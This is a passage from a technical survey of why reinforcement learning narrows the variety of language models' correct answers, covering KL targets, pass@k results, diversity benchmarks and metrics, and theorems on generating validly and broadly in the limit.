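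GX-Chen and colleagues think this explanation borrows an intuition from the wrong setting. Reverse KL picks one hump out of two when the model is a single bell curve and can't cover both. A large language model is much more flexible, and a flexible enough model reaches the same optimum, the target itself, under either direction. In their view the trouble is that the target is already narrow. For any two answers,

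g(y₁)/g(y₂) = [ q₀(y₁)/q₀(y₂) ] · exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β )

With a typical β of 0.001, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by e^100, so the target gives almost no probability to the lower-scoring of two good stories. With verifiable rewards, all correct answers score the same, so the exponential is 1 and the ratio between any two of them is the same as in the starting model. Suppose that model gives a common correct answer a probability of 0.30, a rare correct one 0.02 and wrong answers 0.68. At β = 0.1, the target gives the common answer 0.94, the rare one 0.06 and wrong answers 0.0001. The common answer is still 15 times as likely as the rare one, as it would be at any β.

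But the rare answer's probability has tripled. With a reward of 1 or 0, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1, so a model that reached the target would produce each correct answer at least as often as before. A narrow target can therefore explain why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards fails to even out the answers, but not why a correct answer becomes rarer than it was in the starting model.

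GX-Chen and colleagues' own test suggests that there is also another cause. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for printing either a 1 or a 2. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up printing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The target would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that model hardly ever printed a 2, these runs narrowed the output more than their objective required.

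The extra narrowing can come from the training process. If the model is a softmax over a list of possible answers, the gradient of the average reward with respect to an answer's score is

p(y) · ( R(y) − average reward )

When two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and everything else is wrong, the average reward is 0.5 and the upward pushes are 0.15 and 0.10. The more common answer gets the larger push, although both are equally good, and so becomes even more common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected return itself and describes the KL penalty as only a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's probability. The gradient above then balances when probabilities are proportional to rewards, so equally good answers end up equally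 likely.

Sampling makes the feedback harder to reverse, because an answer that isn't sampled gets no reinforcement of its own. A correct answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 answers, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in 1.6%. Goodfellow's GANs trained on forward KL lost modes for a similar reason.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the probability that a single answer is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *P* at each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

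1 − (1 − P)^k

Suppose a broad model solves each of ten problems 30% of the time, while a narrow model solves five of them 90% of the time and never solves the other five.

| Attempts | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The narrow model is better for a user who wants one answer, but with two or more attempts the broad model is more likely to produce a correct one. Whether that makes the broad model more useful depends on whether anyone can tell correct answers from wrong ones, for example with a proof checker or a set of software tests. A user who takes ten answers from the broad model and can't check them has about seven wrong answers and no way to tell which they are.

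Pass@k is a kind of recall over problems, and like recall measured on supports, it counts even very unlikely successes when *k* is large. As *k* grows, it approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving, so even a model that typed random tokens would eventually solve everything. It also doesn't measure variety among the answers to a single problem, since a model that always writes the same correct proof gets a perfect score.

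### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) disputed the belief, common by early 2025, that RLVR taught language models new ways of reasoning, as reinforcement learning had led game-playing programs to new strategies. They compared open models before and after RLVR on six mathematics benchmarks and on tests of coding and visual reasoning. The models included Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

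The trained models solved more problems with one attempt (*k* = 1), but the starting models solved more when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the mathematics benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained model within 128 attempts. In one training run that Yue and colleagues tracked, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

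Mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so the base models might have guessed some answers correctly. To check, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They chose the hardest problems each model had solved, where fewer than 5% of its attempts were right. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Results were similar on the coding tests, where guessing a correct answer is nearly impossible.

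They concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but does not give it new ones. Part of the evidence was that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's reasoning, though this check used only two problems. Lost randomness did not fully explain why the trained model fell behind the base model. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's helped slightly but did not close the gap. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. Training that reached the exact optimum would have lowered neither score, so the theory of the target distribution is a poor guide to these runs.

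By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model at every *k*. A later paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then consolidates the new solutions with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can therefore be part of a procedure that widens coverage, but the new solutions enter through the teacher, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

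Their negative result comes from early 2025 training recipes applied to fairly small models, so it may not extend to other recipes or larger models. They also left open whether much more training would eventually let a model surpass the base model it started from. Sampling four times as many answers per prompt during training raised pass@k slightly, but not enough to match the base model.

### Changing the divergence

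If reverse KL causes the narrowing, forward KL should reduce it. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics and database queries, with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained with a reverse KL penalty, or with no penalty, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. The paper's method, DPH-RL, first sorts the training problems by difficulty. It trains the model on hard problems using reward with no penalty. On problems the model has nearly mastered, it applies a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, computed from answers the starting model generated before training. DPH-RL beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k.

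However, the experiment changes the source of the training examples as well as the direction of the divergence. Minimising forward KL on the starting model's stored answers is ordinary maximum likelihood training on those answers, which Li, Zhou and colleagues compare to rehearsal. Reverse KL uses only answers the current model generates. The benefit may therefore come from the source of the examples, as it seemed to with GANs.

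GX-Chen and colleagues add a theoretical caution. Rewarding a model and penalising it by forward KL is not the same as minimising forward KL to some fixed target. The optimum is

β q₀(y) / ( Λ − R(y) )

where Λ is a constant larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with equal rewards again keep the ratio they had in the starting model, so this penalty doesn't lift a rare correct answer relative to a common one either.

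Other results are mixed. Li, Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, compares the probabilities within each group of sampled answers with a target based on their rewards. They present it as an approximation to forward KL, although its loss is a squared error. On NP-Bench, a set of hard optimisation problems such as route planning, its solutions scored 43.9% for quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. Better solutions are consistent with wider exploration, but this score doesn't measure how many different solutions the model can find. In contrast, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better for mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because forward KL kept the output more random than was useful.

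The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reverse KL preserves old abilities. It compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers and so minimises forward KL to them. Fine-tuning may have to take probability away from what the model already knew to cover the new examples, while reinforcement learning can shift the model's output towards some rewarded region and leave the rest alone. The 85% figure comes from comparing different penalties within reinforcement learning, so it doesn't contradict this argument.

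Changing the target is more direct. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a threshold for a good answer and take as an anchor, *z*, the good answer that the starting model finds most probable. They then replace the reward of every good answer with

R(z) + β [ log q₀(z) − log q₀(y) ]

The added term cancels q₀(y) in the target, so all good answers become equally likely. In the earlier example, the rare correct answer would get a bonus of 0.1 × ln 15, or 0.27. In the test with 1s and 2s, many runs with the new reward produced 1s and 2s about equally often.

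The gain was smaller on open-ended questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on users' conversations and counted how many functionally distinct answers it gave. The starting model averaged 4.01, GRPO 3.96 and the new method 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only 4.62 clearly stands out, and GRPO's count barely fell. A diversity measure based on the meaning of the answers fell from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193 with every training method, including the new one.

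### Counting different correct answers

Pass@k would not detect a model that solved every problem in only one way. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark designed to detect this. Its problems come from five domains, including graph colouring, Python coding and planning under constraints. Each problem has several correct solutions, and the program that checks an answer also identifies which solution it is.

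Counting the distinct correct solutions in a batch doesn't isolate variety, because a more accurate model has more chances to produce them. Suppose one model is right 20% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly among four solutions. Another is always right but gives one solution 90% of the time and a second one 10% of the time. In eight attempts the first finds 1.35 distinct solutions on average and the second 1.57. So d'Aliberti and colleagues use the probability that two correct answers differ:

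1 − Σ_c p_c²

where p_c is the share of correct answers that use solution *c*. The first model scores 0.75 and the second 0.18.

For Qwen2.5-3B, this score fell in 14 of 15 comparisons (three training algorithms in each of the five domains). Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, that number was as low as 22.

Seven large commercial and open models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, answered 99.1% of the problems correctly but nearly always repeated their answers, with an average variety score of 0.23. The most varied model with fewer than two billion parameters scored 0.57 for variety but answered only 27% correctly. On the graph problems at the third difficulty level, all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were valid, but eight attempts produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. More attempts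 barely increased variety, and on the Python problems, which had several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts found between one and four.

We can't tell from these figures whether reinforcement learning narrowed the large models, because nobody outside the companies can test the versions from before that training. Repeating one good colouring is also not a fault if the user wants only one. But the narrowness limits any method that samples many answers and picks the best. Different models converged on different solutions, so combining the answers of two models covered more solutions than either did alone.

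To keep solutions from disappearing, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution when the model first finds it. Alongside the usual reinforcement learning, training then keeps raising the likelihood of all the stored examples, with equal weight. This partly restores maximum likelihood, since the extra loss is forward KL to an even distribution over the solutions found so far, apart from an adjustment for length. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on the easiest level, the method raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 90% relative to the GRPO variant, with 1.9 times the effective number of solutions. The method can't store a solution that the model has never found. A KL penalty is limited instead by the variety already in the starting model, which in two of the domains was large enough for the penalty to do better.

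### Precision and recall for text

Stories and essays have no checker, so researchers return to comparing samples. They convert each text to a vector with a pretrained language model and apply methods developed for images. MAUVE, from 2021, groups the vectors into clusters and compares the human and generated shares of each cluster, as Sajjadi and colleagues did for pictures. It then mixes the two distributions in every proportion, r = λp + (1 − λ)q, and plots the points

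( exp(−c KL(q ‖ r)), exp(−c KL(p ‖ r)) )

where *c* is a scaling constant. The score is the area under this curve, between 0 and 1, and higher is better. The curve separates the two kinds of error, but the area combines them again. In 2024 Le Bronnec and colleagues adapted Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method to text and reported precision and recall separately.

Verine and colleagues used precision and recall when they trained Olmo-1B, a small language model, to write stories from prompts. They had found that adjusting the temperature rarely raises recall, so they changed the pretraining loss instead. Some of their losses multiply each token's log-likelihood by q^(1 − α), where *q* is the probability the model currently gives that token. At α = 1 this is maximum likelihood. At α = 0.5, the setting of an earlier method named GOLD, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a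 weight of 0.1, so unlikely tokens have less influence on training. At α = 1.4 the same token gets a weight of 6.3. Another loss is designed for a chosen point on the precision-recall curve.

| Training loss | Precision | Recall | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 81.4 | 8.9 | 0.104 |
| GOLD (α = 0.5) | 99.3 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| α = 1.4 | 54.2 | 11.9 | 0.068 |
| Aimed at a point on the curve | 81.3 | 12.6 | 0.096 |

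Nearly all of GOLD's stories resemble human ones in the feature space, but they cover almost none of the range of human stories. The last loss matches maximum likelihood on precision and has higher recall, yet its MAUVE score is lower.

For programming problems, Verine and colleagues defined precision as pass@1 and recall as pass@100 minus pass@1. Recall can therefore rise just because pass@1 falls. On one set of problems, the model trained with maximum likelihood had a precision of 42.0 and a recall of 36.6, while the model trained with α = 1.4 had 30.1 and 46.1. The second model's pass@100 was lower, at 76.2 against 78.6, even though its higher recall was supposed to indicate more varied answers. With a larger model based on Llama 3.1, the same change in training did raise pass@100, from 47.8 to 51.6.

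Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, avoid nearest-neighbour balls and divide a single distance into two parts. Let *W* be the Wasserstein distance between the generated and the reference texts, *N* the average distance from a generated text to its nearest reference text, and κ the average distance between two random reference texts. Then

fidelity = exp( −N/κ )

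diversity = exp( −(W − N)/κ )

Suppose half the reference texts are at 0 on a line and half at 10, so κ is 5. If every generated text is at 1, then *N* is 1 and *W* is 5, which gives a fidelity of 0.82 and a diversity of 0.45. If half the generated texts are at 1 and half at 11, fidelity stays at 0.82 and diversity rises to 1. A 90–10 split between the same two points gives a diversity of 0.53, so diversity also falls when a mode is too rare but not missing, which ordinary recall often fails to detect.

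Wang and colleagues designed the fidelity and diversity measures to judge training data. They generated several increasingly varied sets of artificial school mathematics problems. Fidelity stayed about the same across the sets, while diversity rose as intended. Models trained on the more diverse sets solved more of the real problems.

### Recall relative to what?

Everyone measured the recall of image models against photographs, but the recall of a language model after reinforcement learning can be measured against at least four references. The starting model in the earlier example gives a common correct answer with probability 0.30, a rare correct answer with probability 0.02 and wrong answers with probability 0.68. Suppose that people who attempt the problem give the common answer 50% of the time, the rare one 40% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. The table gives the share of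 each reference that two trained models still produce. One model has lost only the wrong answers, and the other has also lost the rare correct one.

| Reference | Both correct answers kept | Only the common answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the starting model writes | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Human answers | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The starting model's correct answers | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| All correct answers, counted equally | 1.00 | 0.50 |

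Both models have lost about 70% of their range by the first standard, and nearly all of what they lost was errors. A KL penalty enforces this standard, since it penalizes the model for dropping wrong answers as well as good ones. The third standard is the target that Kruszewski and colleagues propose, the starting model with its wrong answers removed, and losing the rare answer hardly matters by it. GX-Chen and colleagues' modified reward and ModeBench both aim at the fourth standard.

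Human text is the right reference for a model meant to imitate how people write, including how often they make mistakes, but a poor one for mathematics, where the most valuable answer may be one nobody has written down. Someone searching for new proofs or molecules would want all correct answers, but can rarely list them.

Open-ended questions have no complete list of valid answers, so we can count a model's different answers but not calculate its recall. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades when asked a hundred times to name a shade of blue. The paper's training method gives the model one of several numbered roles and rewards an answer for differing from those of the other roles, provided that its quality is high enough. The trained model named 40 shades when the prompts included the roles. It also scored about 10 percentage points higher on average on general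 tests of ability.

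## Is the trade-off unavoidable? Theorems on generating validly and broadly

Language models lose variety during reinforcement learning because of particular objectives and training runs, so a better method might avoid the loss. Since 2024, theorists have asked more generally whether every generator that learns from examples, however powerful, must give up variety to avoid mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, posed this question as a game without probabilities or neural networks.

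### Generation in the limit

A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. An adversary and a generator both know a countable, possibly infinite list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The adversary secretly picks one as the target *K* and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each revealed string, the generator outputs a string of its own and is not told whether it belongs to *K*. The generator generates in the limit if, from some step onwards, every output belongs to *K* and has not yet been revealed.

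Naming the target is harder than generating from it. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each *s* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the set of integers from −*s* up. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and up", then reveals −1 and more positive numbers until the learner guesses "−1 and up", and so on. If the learner keeps making these guesses, every integer eventually appears, so the target is the set of all integers and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often. If the learner ever stops, the adversary goes no lower, and the target is a set that the learner fails to name. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identification in the limit is impossible even for some simple collections of languages, and in 1980 Dana Angluin characterised the collections that allow it.

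Generating is easy in this family, because any number larger than a revealed one is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Call a candidate consistent if it contains every string revealed so far.
2. Call it critical if it is consistent and lies inside every consistent candidate earlier on the list.
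3. At step *t*, find the last critical language among the first *t* candidates and output its first unseen string.

The critical languages are nested, each inside the one before. Any candidate listed before *K* that lacks some string of *K* is eliminated when the adversary reveals that string. After finitely many steps, *K* is therefore permanently critical, and every critical language after it on the list is a subset of *K*. Once the algorithm has also reached *K* on the list, all its outputs are valid, though it can never determine that this has happened.

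### Why the output narrows

Since the algorithm can't tell whether its current guess is too large, it keeps moving to smaller ones. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a family of candidates for which this works badly. Candidate Lᵢ contains the numbers from 1 to *i* and every number from 2ⁱ upwards, so L₁ is the set of all positive integers and the other candidates are subsets of it. The target is L₁, and the adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on in order.

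| Step | Revealed | Language the algorithm generates from | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | all positive integers | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1–2, and everything from 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1–3, and everything from 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 1–4, and everything from 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 1–10, and everything from 1,024 | 1,024 |

By step *t*, the candidates between L₁ and Lₜ have dropped out, but Lₜ still fits and lies inside L₁, so the algorithm generates from Lₜ. All its outputs are valid, but they are powers of two, which make up only 19 of the first million numbers.

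The narrowing is unnecessary in this family. Each candidate is missing only finitely many numbers, so a generator that always output the smallest unused number would make finitely many mistakes (at most 1,013 if the target were L₁₀) and then produce only valid outputs. If the target were L₁, it would produce at least about half the numbers before the adversary did. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether some algorithm could keep its breadth on every list.

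### The impossibility of full breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that a generator usually cannot be valid and also have full breadth. In their main setting, the examples are random draws from a distribution that gives positive probability to every string of *K* and to nothing else. The generator trained on these draws is also a distribution over strings. It is valid if it can output only unseen strings of *K*, and it has full breadth if it can output all of them. Full breadth corresponds to a finite forward KL, and validity to a finite reverse KL.

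An example with integers shows the difficulty. If the target is "0 and up", a valid generator must eventually become unable to output −1. The adversary waits until then, reveals −1, waits until the generator can't output −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, but at infinitely many steps the generator can't produce any of the lower numbers that haven't yet appeared.

The general theorem has two conditions:

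- The collection of candidates is not identifiable in the limit.
- Some procedure can decide, from a generator's description and a string, whether the generator could ever output that string.

When both conditions hold, no training algorithm can make the probability of producing a valid generator with full breadth tend to 1 for every target and distribution. Most interesting collections are not identifiable. The decision procedure exists for any generator that writes one token at a time and computes each token in finite time. This includes language models, even those that call other programs. The procedure goes through a string token by token and checks whether the generator could have chosen each one.

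The proof turns a successful generator into a learner that identifies the target *K*. After *n* examples, the learner takes the set of everything the generator could output and adds the examples. It compares this set with each of the first *n* candidates on the first *n* possible strings, and guesses the first candidate that agrees. Once the set equals *K*, the target always agrees. Any earlier candidate that differs from *K* is ruled out when the comparison reaches a string on which they differ. The guess therefore settles on *K*, which is impossible if the collection is not identifiable.

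Kalavasis and colleagues showed that random examples do not make a non-identifiable collection identifiable. For any learner, there is a target and a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/3, the learner guesses wrong infinitely often. It follows that no learner's chance of error can settle below one half for every target and distribution. If it did, one could split the data into batches, run the learner on each and take a majority vote. Errors would then become so rare that they would almost surely stop, contradicting the first result.

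For identifiable collections, they give an algorithm that achieves both goals, with a failure probability that falls almost exponentially in the number of examples. For other collections, allowing the generator to miss any finite number of strings doesn't help much. The task is still impossible under the same conditions if the generator's range of outputs must eventually stop changing.

In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) proved a similar negative result for generators that must be able to list all the remaining strings of *K*. Both groups later showed that full breadth is impossible for collections that violate a variant of Angluin's criterion, even without the decision procedure.

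### Adding negative examples

Full breadth is possible for every countable collection if the learner also sees strings labelled as invalid, because an invalid string can rule out a guess that is too large, which valid examples never do. In the integer family, the label "−4 is invalid" is enough to rule out the guess that the target contains all integers. The learner can guess the first candidate that fits all the labels so far and generate from the whole of it. Every wrong candidate before *K* eventually fails to fit, so the learner settles on *K*.

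Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback. But the theorem assumes that every string eventually gets a correct label, and it shows only that this information is sufficient, not that a given training method uses it well. In reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, a checker labels both right and wrong answers, and models still lose correct solutions.

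### A guaranteed share of the language

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked for a share of the language instead of all of it. List the strings of *K* in a fixed order, for instance by importance, and let *O* be the set of all strings of *K* that the generator ever outputs. The lower density of *O* in *K* is

lim inf (n → ∞) of |O ∩ {first n strings of K}| / n

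The lower density is the lowest level that the share keeps approaching as *n* grows. Among the positive integers, the even numbers have lower density 1/2 and the powers of two have lower density 0.

No deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows *K*, because the adversary can keep revealing the earliest string that neither side has used. The limit is 1/2 because the algorithm outputs one string for each string revealed. With ten outputs per revealed string, it would be 10/11. Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm guaranteed 1/8 for every countable list. Later that year, their *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2. If the adversary reveals only part of *K*, with lower density α, the guarantee is α/2.

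Cai and colleagues reach 1/2 with a simpler algorithm, which also works through nested guesses but narrows them slowly. A counter τ rises with every change of guess, and the algorithm considers a further candidate only after keeping the same guess for 2^τ steps. When a revealed string contradicts the guess, the algorithm returns to the narrowest earlier guess that still fits.

Such a string is a loss, since the algorithm could not have produced it from its current guess. Before narrowing, however, the algorithm had produced 2^τ smaller strings from the wider guess, with a different τ for each loss. So after a finite starting period, *w* losses among the first *n* strings require 2 + 4 + … + 2^w ≤ n, which allows fewer than 20 losses in the first million. Each remaining string that the adversary reveals first is paired with a smaller string that the algorithm produced one step earlier, so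 the algorithm gets at least nearly half of the strings. If the adversary must fix its order in advance, a randomised algorithm can guarantee a share of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, on average, which is the best possible.

These guarantees are compatible with the impossibility of full breadth because density counts everything a generator outputs over an endless run, while breadth concerns what it could output at one moment. Suppose the target is the integers, and a cautious generator always outputs the smallest unused number above the lowest one revealed. If the adversary works down through 0, −1, −2 and so on, occasionally repeating a positive number the generator has already output, the generator outputs every positive number before the adversary does. Those numbers make up half the target when the integers are ordered by absolute value, even though at every moment there are infinitely many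 negative numbers the generator could not output.

### Holes in the output

The cautious generator never produces a negative number in that run, yet its overall share is still one half. To detect such gaps, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) measure breadth by lower Banach density, the lowest share over all long stretches of the target, in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*. They do so because language models represent similar texts by nearby points, so a long stretch with few outputs could be a neglected topic or style.

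The generator can fill the hole in the integer example by risking one wrong output. Whenever the adversary reveals a new lowest number *m*, the generator outputs *m* − 1. If the target is "−*s* and up", the generator is wrong exactly once, when the adversary reveals −*s*. If the target is all the integers and the adversary works downwards through the unused numbers, the generator outputs every other negative number.

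No such gamble works for every list. Kleinberg and Wei proved that for some countable lists, an adversary can make any eventually valid generator produce almost nothing in arbitrarily long stretches of the target. A candidate is a limit if every finite set of its strings is also contained in some smaller candidate. Suppose we remove every candidate that isn't a limit, then do the same to those that remain, and so on. If finitely many rounds empty the list, a generator can guarantee a density of 1/2 on all long stretches. The integer family takes two rounds, because only the set of all integers is a limit.

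*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) gives the exact best guarantee for every target whose strings lie on a line, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The adversary begins with strings from a small candidate. Since that candidate might be the target, the generator must eventually stay inside it. The adversary then reveals a string from the next larger candidate. This makes a new layer of strings safe to use, but the adversary has already taken one of them. If a stretch contains *m* strings of a layer, the generator is guaranteed at most *m*/2 of them, rounded down. It is therefore guaranteed nothing with one string per layer, half with two, and a third with three.

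In two or more dimensions, where every rectangular box counts as a region, long thin boxes can force a density of zero even if the generator is given the target. There may also be no best generator. Kleinberg and Wei construct a family with a special target on which some generator guarantees a density of 1/4, while another guarantees 1/2 on all the other targets. But if a single generator guarantees *x* on the special target and *y* on each of the others, then *x* + *y* is at most 1/2, so its designer has to choose which targets to favour.

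### Errors that never stop

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow the generator to keep making errors forever, in at most a share β of the steps. Countable collections of languages don't require this, since finitely many errors are enough for a lower density of 1/2. But for every β above 0, they construct an uncountable collection that a generator can handle at error rate β but at no lower rate.

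A generator can't always gain breadth by accepting more errors. For every such error rate β and every density α from 0 to 1/2, there is a collection on which a generator can achieve both β and α, but accepting more errors can't raise the density above α, and accepting less breadth can't bring the error rate below β. The precision-recall frontier for such a collection is a single corner, so there is no trade-off between the two.

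### Missing information and limited capacity

All these theorems allow the generator unlimited computing power. Li and Malik's remedy for dropped modes, a larger model, would therefore not help with a collection that isn't identifiable, because the generator lacks information about the target.

The theorems are therefore a poor explanation for many of the dropped modes found in experiments. GAN-10 did not lose handwritten 2s for lack of information about what was valid, since those 2s were in its training set. Nor was that why language models lost solutions during reinforcement learning, since a checker would have accepted them.

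The definitions also fit real models only loosely. Full breadth depends on which strings a generator can produce, not how often it produces them, so even Model B, with its seven neglected modes, is valid and has full breadth. A language model that samples from its whole distribution gives every string some probability, so it has full breadth but counts as invalid, however rarely it errs. Kleinberg and Wei also do not present their algorithms as efficient procedures for finite samples.

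The uncertainty behind the theorems arises in practice when some material is rare. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidate languages, all strings and only the strings of even length. A learner that guesses "even" until it sees an odd-length string will identify the target in the limit, but no fixed number of examples is always enough. After a thousand even strings, a generator may be wrong to output odd ones, but may miss half the language if it doesn't. A thousand even strings in a row would be practically impossible if half the data were odd, but if only one example in a million were odd, a sample of that size would contain no odd strings 99.9% of the time. Training a larger network on that sample would not remove the uncertainty.
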